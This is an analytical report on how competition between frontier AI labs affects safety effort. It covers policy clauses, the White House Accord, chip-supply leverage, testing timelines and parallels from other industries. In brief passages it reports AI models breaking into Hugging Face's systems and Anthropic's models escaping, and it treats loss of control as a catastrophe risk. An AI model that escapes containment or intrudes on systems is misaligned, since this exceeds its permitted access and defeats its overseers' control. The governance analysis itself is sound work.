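The clearest case of a leader slowing down came in late November. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which had the highest-scoring model, delayed the first main stage of training its next one until at least January because of safety and security concerns. OpenAI echoed the CEO's call for guardrails. The delay may have set Anthropic back less than it seems, because a lab loses less by waiting when it expects a large delivery of computing capacity. SpaceX was due to finish delivering Anthropic's leased capacity in December, and many of Anthropic's TPUs will arrive from 2027.

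### What the White House Accord leaves out

On 29 September, the heads of Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta) agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Each company promised internal controls on its models, an internal team to make sure the controls work, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results.

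The Accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The signatories have since set themselves deadlines of 31 December for hiring the auditors and January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

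Gan applies his model to the Accord and finds that the agreement would not slow the race, because each lab would still gain as much from going faster. Audits could make labs do more safety work, but the labs would offset part of the benefit by doing more capability research. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, the three labs would increase capability research from 50% to 75%, leaving no compute for customers. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, the probability would be 4%.

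The auditors might still help indirectly if they showed each lab what its rivals were building. The Accord does not require the companies to publish the results, so this may not happen.

Labs that wanted to agree on a slower pace would be unsure whether the law allowed it. Lawfare quotes a market-leading developer as expecting to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. The article argues that uncertainty about antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, discourages labs from cooperating on safety. Amodei also thinks some useful forms of coordination would need government support.

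### Who could slow the race through chips

A government that controlled the supply of chips would not have to rely on the labs' restraint. Supply is easier to control when only a few companies design the chips. Nvidia and Google together designed almost nine tenths of the new AI compute sold in the last quarter of 2025, so a rule that bound those two companies would have covered most of it. If Amazon and AMD grow, a rule will have to bind more companies to be as effective.

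All these designers still depend on TSMC for manufacturing and on the same three memory makers. A lab that replaces Nvidia chips with TPUs is just as dependent on TSMC, so a government could still control the lab's supply through TSMC. Only Huawei's separate manufacturing chain escapes this control.

Adding chip sellers weakens voluntary limits more than legal ones. Suppose each seller has an 80% chance of refusing to supply a reckless lab, independently of the others. With four sellers instead of one, the chance that the lab gets no chips falls from 80% to 41%. A law could bind all four. The Accord's signatories include Nvidia and Google but not Amazon or AMD, so even a speed limit added to the Accord would not cover two of Anthropic's chip suppliers.

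Some sellers would also have a conflict of interest. TPUs make up between 45% and 65% of Anthropic's commitments listed earlier, depending on how much of its Google contract is for TPUs. Google could therefore slow Anthropic considerably by withholding them. But this would help Google DeepMind, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether Google was acting for safety or to hurt a competitor. Nvidia would be a more neutral enforcer because it doesn't run a lab that competes at the frontier.

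Controlling chip sales would limit how much compute a lab has, but not how the lab uses it. Gan's common rule restricts the share that goes to capability research, so somebody would have to check how labs use their chips. Cloud companies are in a good position to help, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their compute. Google's direct TPU sales reduce their ability to help, because the customer runs those chips in its own data center, where no cloud company can monitor their use or cut off access.

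## Check the models against how competitors have behaved

Most of the race models predict that a lab takes less care when a rival is close, at least under some conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written down what they would do if a rival took fewer precautions. Their behavior since then provides a rough test of the models' prediction.

### What labs have written about careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what safeguards each one requires. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that allows it to relax its requirements for a capability if another developer builds or releases a system with that capability but without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause.

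A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had a similar provision, and Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. The table compares the clauses. The last row uses the July 2026 wording, from *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Policy | When the clause applies | What the lab may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival has a dangerous capability without comparable safeguards | Adjust its own safeguards for that capability | Confirm the facts, announce the change, judge that overall risk does not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the rival |
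| Anthropic, May 2025 | A rival reaches a dangerous capability, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards, and so seriously endangers the world | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI and press the US government to regulate |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead | End a delay it had promised to make while ahead | None, though it says it would strongly consider pausing anyway |

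Both 2025 clauses assume that a lab's safeguards achieve little if a rival has none. This is reasonable for misuse. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon can use the unprotected model, so a lab's refusal prevents less harm than it otherwise would. The argument is much weaker for accidents, because a rival's carelessness does not reduce the danger that a lab's own model could escape its control.

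Anthropic's 2026 policy closely resembles the model in *Racing to the precipice*, in which the leader's safety depends on its lead. Anthropic promises to delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is dramatically speeding up AI progress. The top three labs were so close in November 2026 that Anthropic would have struggled to show that it had such a lead. Extra chips for a trailing lab could therefore mean that the leader's written promise to delay no longer applies.

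Anthropic makes another promise for when it is not ahead. If all competitors with highly capable models can show that they have contained the risk, Anthropic will match them or delay until it can. The promise does not apply if even one of those competitors cannot show this. Suppose each rival independently has a 20% chance of lacking strong safeguards. The chance that at least one lacks them is 49% with three rivals and 59% with four, so a new chip supplier that brings in a fourth rival makes the promise less likely to apply.

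### Did competition cause the 2026 rewrite?

Anthropic said that competition was at least part of the reason it changed its safety policy. Under the earlier policy, the company would have paused training of a sufficiently capable model until the required security was in place, whatever its rivals did, unless it used the footnote. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic explained that if careful labs paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

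This is the clearest documented case of competition weakening a safety commitment, but Anthropic was responding to a race it expected, since it wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". The change was also smaller than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the rewrite, points out that earlier versions always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

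Commentators disagreed about how much this mattered. TheZvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, described the main change as the end of a commitment not to release potentially unsafe models if someone else had done so first. GovAI, a research group that studies AI governance, said in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company will not keep. It also worried that other labs would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. That race to the bottom in promises could happen before any lab became less careful in practice.

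Anthropic then paused some training in September 2026 and delayed its next model in November, although it had no clear lead and the new policy probably did not require either step. A lab can take more or fewer precautions than it promises, and these two steps do not fit a simple story of declining care.

### Has testing become shorter?

OpenAI appears to spend much less time testing its models before release than it used to. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some testers had less than a week to examine its model o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* also mentions reports that the company had cut its safety reviews significantly since GPT-4.

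The timing fits the race models. OpenAI tested GPT-4 when no rival had a model as good, but by April 2025 a different company was taking the lead every few weeks.

But OpenAI had also changed how it builds and tests models. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that OpenAI could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that it had built automated tests to keep up. The number of days alone doesn't show whether a week of automated tests on a modest update reveals as much as a month spent testing an entirely new model by hand. It may, but some dangers only become apparent after people have used a model for a while.

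Anthropic's record shows the same problem in reverse, since a change that loosened its testing schedule may have made the tests more thorough. Its original policy required a full round of dangerous-capability tests at least every three months. In October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly. Anthropic (2026) also discloses that one round finished three days late and that the extra days improved its quality.

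Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, show why weaker testing would matter. In their model, tests can miss a dangerous capability but never report one that isn't there. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level of danger, the chance that they detect a model beyond a danger threshold is

1 − exp(−k × d)

where d is how far the model has passed the threshold and k is the sensitivity of the tests. Suppose d is in months of progress and k is 1. The tests then have a 90% chance of detecting the crossing once the model is 2.3 months past the threshold. If a lab halves its testing and this halves k, it takes 4.6 months of progress to reach the same 90%.

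The extra 2.3 months is about as long as the gaps between the leading labs, so a lab that cut its testing to keep up could pass a danger threshold and build another generation of models before noticing it had done so. Bova and colleagues name competition between labs and uncertainty about how capabilities will develop as the two main causes of such failures. Their simulations estimate the effects of weaker testing, but not how often competition leads to it.

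### Labs that slowed down while rivals were close

OpenAI had a good opportunity to put speed first in August 2026. Its best released model was slightly behind Anthropic's, and it was developing Astra, a much stronger model. Early tests did not prove that Astra could break into well-defended computer systems by itself, but OpenAI could not rule this out.

OpenAI slowed Astra's development, added safety tests and stopped internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's framework required safeguards during development for a model at the critical level, and the company followed it even though the evidence was uncertain. In the model in *Racing to the precipice*, a lab that is slightly behind never slows down like this unless it has already accepted that it will lose.

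OpenAI then tightened its rules further. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, proposed requiring developers to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for three stages: isolated test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model, and protections against misuse after release.

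According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI said that pausing training put it at a competitive disadvantage, and argued that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground. The company now wants all frontier developers to show that their safeguards work each time their models pass an agreed threshold. Its actions show that a lab can bear such a disadvantage, though its proposal suggests that it doesn't expect to keep doing so alone.

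OpenAI faced other pressures besides rivalry. Its models had just broken into Hugging Face's systems, and another incident could have brought lawsuits, regulation and lost customers. Astra's case therefore shows that visible danger can outweigh close competition for a while. It is weaker evidence of how a lab would behave if the danger were equally large but nobody had seen an accident.

### Can labs compete on safety?

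If customers prefer safer AI, a close rival could make a lab more careful. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) explain in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that ordinary markets work this way only when customers can tell how safe a product is and the company loses sales, reputation or money in court if the product causes harm.

AI meets these conditions only partly. If an AI agent deletes a business's files, the business notices at once and can switch to another supplier, so competition should reward reliability. But a customer can't check whether a model would help a stranger attack a power grid, and might not suffer if it did. Askell and colleagues compare this to a recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen cars with a possible brake fault. The fault endangered drivers, who might pay more for better brakes, and pedestrians, who had no part in the purchase.

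Labs make competing claims about safety. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that when OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic argued that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might make such a pause necessary. Two weeks later, news broke that Anthropic's own models had escaped and that it had paused too. Customers had no way to check Anthropic's claim in August. Competition on safety may therefore reward the most convincing claims more than the best safeguards, unless outside auditors test the claims.

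Labs sometimes compete on safety without pressure from customers. Anthropic's policy commits it to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguard if that safeguard is clearly better and costs about the same to adopt. Such a rule helps inexpensive improvements spread between labs but does little for expensive ones. Anthropic does not promise to delay a model in order to match a rival's safeguard.

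### Why the labs' record cannot settle the matter

There are too few labs to test the models reliably against their behavior. Suppose that four of five labs reduced their testing after a rival received a large delivery of chips. If the delivery had no effect and each lab was equally likely to test more or less, at least four of the five would still test less 19% of the time. The evidence is even weaker because labs copy each other and respond to the same news, so their decisions are not independent.

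Too much else changed between early 2023 and late 2026 to isolate the effect of competition. As the gap between the leading labs shrank, their models became far more capable, labs automated much of their testing, OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents caused real incidents, and the US government took a growing interest. More danger should lead to more safety work even if competition reduces it, so an increase in safeguards does not show that competition is harmless. A decline in testing days does not show that competition is to blame either, because automation could also have shortened testing.

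The public evidence is also selective. A lab can earn praise by announcing that it delayed a model for safety reasons, but it has a strong incentive not to disclose the tests it skipped to release one early.

Most importantly, no one has a measure of safety effort that is comparable over time. An example in Dean and Larsen's proposal shows how much depends on definitions. Dean and Larsen imagine a lab that uses 64% of its compute for research on capabilities, 4% for other research such as safety, and 4% for classifiers that block dangerous requests. Almost all the rest serves customers or sits idle. This one lab could report any of four safety shares:

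| What counts as safety | Share of all compute | Share of compute excluding customers and idle chips |
|---|---|---|
| Non-capabilities research only | 4% | 6% |
| Research and classifiers | 8% | 11% |

A lab that switched from reporting the lowest figure to the highest would seem to have nearly tripled its safety effort, even though it had changed nothing. Anthropic's estimate of 6% for one week in July 2026 covers its research and development compute, so it is closest to the top right figure and can't be compared with a share of total compute from another lab.

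Even an agreed definition would involve compromises. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, prefer to count doubtful work as capabilities research, because labs might otherwise relabel it to get around a limit. This approach is sensible for enforcing a limit, but it would make safety shares look lower, as Dean and Larsen's method does.

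### Evidence from three other fields

Other industries have many more competitors and better measures of quality than frontier AI does. Three studies find that competition is associated with lower quality, though none of these fields closely resembles AI.

Scientists often race to be the first to publish a protein's structure. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that records objective measures of each structure's quality. They estimated how important each project would have looked before it began, and found that more promising projects attracted more competitors, took less time and produced lower-quality structures.

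Important structures might be harder to determine well, which would produce the same pattern even if competition had no effect. Hill and Stein therefore compared ordinary academic groups with scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first. The link between a project's promise and lower quality was weaker for those scientists, which suggests that competition caused some of the decline in quality. But the study compares more valuable prizes with less valuable ones, while new chips would mainly change who can compete for the same prize.

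Credit ratings offer a closer parallel to the arrival of a new competitor. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the business of judging whether companies would repay their debts until a smaller agency, Fitch, grew into a serious rival. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), by Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn, compares ratings across industries and years in which Fitch's market share differed. Where Fitch grew more, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting which companies would default.

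Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang re-examined that finding in 2015 and found no such effect of Fitch's growth once they accounted for other differences between industries. Fitch may have grown most in industries where ratings would have been higher anyway. The same problem would affect a study of AI labs, because chip suppliers choose their customers and may choose the labs that are changing fastest.

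The largest sample comes from vehicle inspections. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Victor Bennett and colleagues analyzed 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 facilities in New York State. Facilities with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of vehicles and were more likely to lose customers whose vehicles they failed. The state capped the price of a test, so facilities had little room to compete on price and more reason to compete on leniency.

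What these businesses gain from lower quality, and who suffers from it, determines how far the results carry over to AI.

| Field | What a competitor gains from lower quality | Who bears most of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | It publishes first | Scientists who rely on the structure |
| Credit ratings | It attracts companies that want a high rating | Investors |
| Emissions tests | It attracts drivers who want to pass | People who breathe the polluted air |
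| Frontier AI | It releases better models sooner | Outsiders and customers, and in a catastrophe the lab as well |

Protein research most closely resembles the AI race because the prize for finishing first makes people hurry. Ratings and emissions tests differ because the paying customer wants a lenient result. Some AI customers want models that refuse fewer requests, but hardly anyone wants a model that escapes its test environment.

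In the other three fields, someone other than the careless competitor bears most of the harm. This is similar to an AI model helping a criminal attack a stranger, so for that kind of harm the studies support the worry that competition reduces care. In a loss of control over AI, the lab's own staff and owners would be among the victims, which gives the lab a reason for caution that an emissions tester lacks. We therefore can't use the studies to estimate how large the effect would be for the catastrophes in the race models, even if the direction of the effect is the same.

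### What would tell the models apart

A large delivery of chips to one lab would be a useful test, because the models disagree about how the labs would respond.

| What happens | Model | Predicted response |
|---|---|---|
| The second lab nearly catches up | *Racing to the precipice* | The leader takes less care |
| The second lab nearly catches up | Fudenberg and Koh, if the danger is high | The leader slows down |
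| The second lab nearly catches up | Stafford and colleagues, if enmity is high | The second lab takes more care |
| A new lab draws level with the others | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Labs put a larger share of their resources into speed |
| A new lab draws level with the others | Gan, if entry makes no existing lab less dangerous | Each existing lab does slightly less capability research |

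To see these responses, outsiders would need each lab's safety compute and testing time from before and after the delivery. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues for the kind of audited compute reports that Dean and Larsen also suggest. If a lab's safety share averaged 6% and varied by about one percentage point between reports, six reports before the delivery and six after could reveal a drop of a little over one point. With reports every two weeks, that would take about six months, and the audits would have to begin before the delivery.

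Testing time needs a better measure too. A lab could report how many days testers had with the final version of a model, how much of the testing was automated, and which planned tests it dropped. Comparing updates of similar size would avoid measuring a minor revision against a model like GPT-4.

Labs can see most large chip deliveries coming, so the delivery date alone is not enough to show how rivals responded. Rivals could read about Anthropic's coming TPUs in its prospectus, and may have already changed their plans. Unexpected delays would be more informative. If a construction problem delayed a supplier's data center, the race would change for a reason unrelated to any lab's attitude to safety. Researchers could then see whether rivals used the extra months for more testing. They should look most closely at the lab nearest in the race to the delayed one, since *Racing to the precipice*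 predicts little reaction from labs further away.

Anthropic's own policy offers a more direct test. The company has promised that if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can show that the risk is contained. If the TPUs arriving from 2027 gave it such a lead and it kept the promise, that would support the view that a longer lead makes AI development safer. If Anthropic instead used the lead to go faster, or concluded that the lead wasn't significant after all, the case for giving a leader extra chips would be much weaker.
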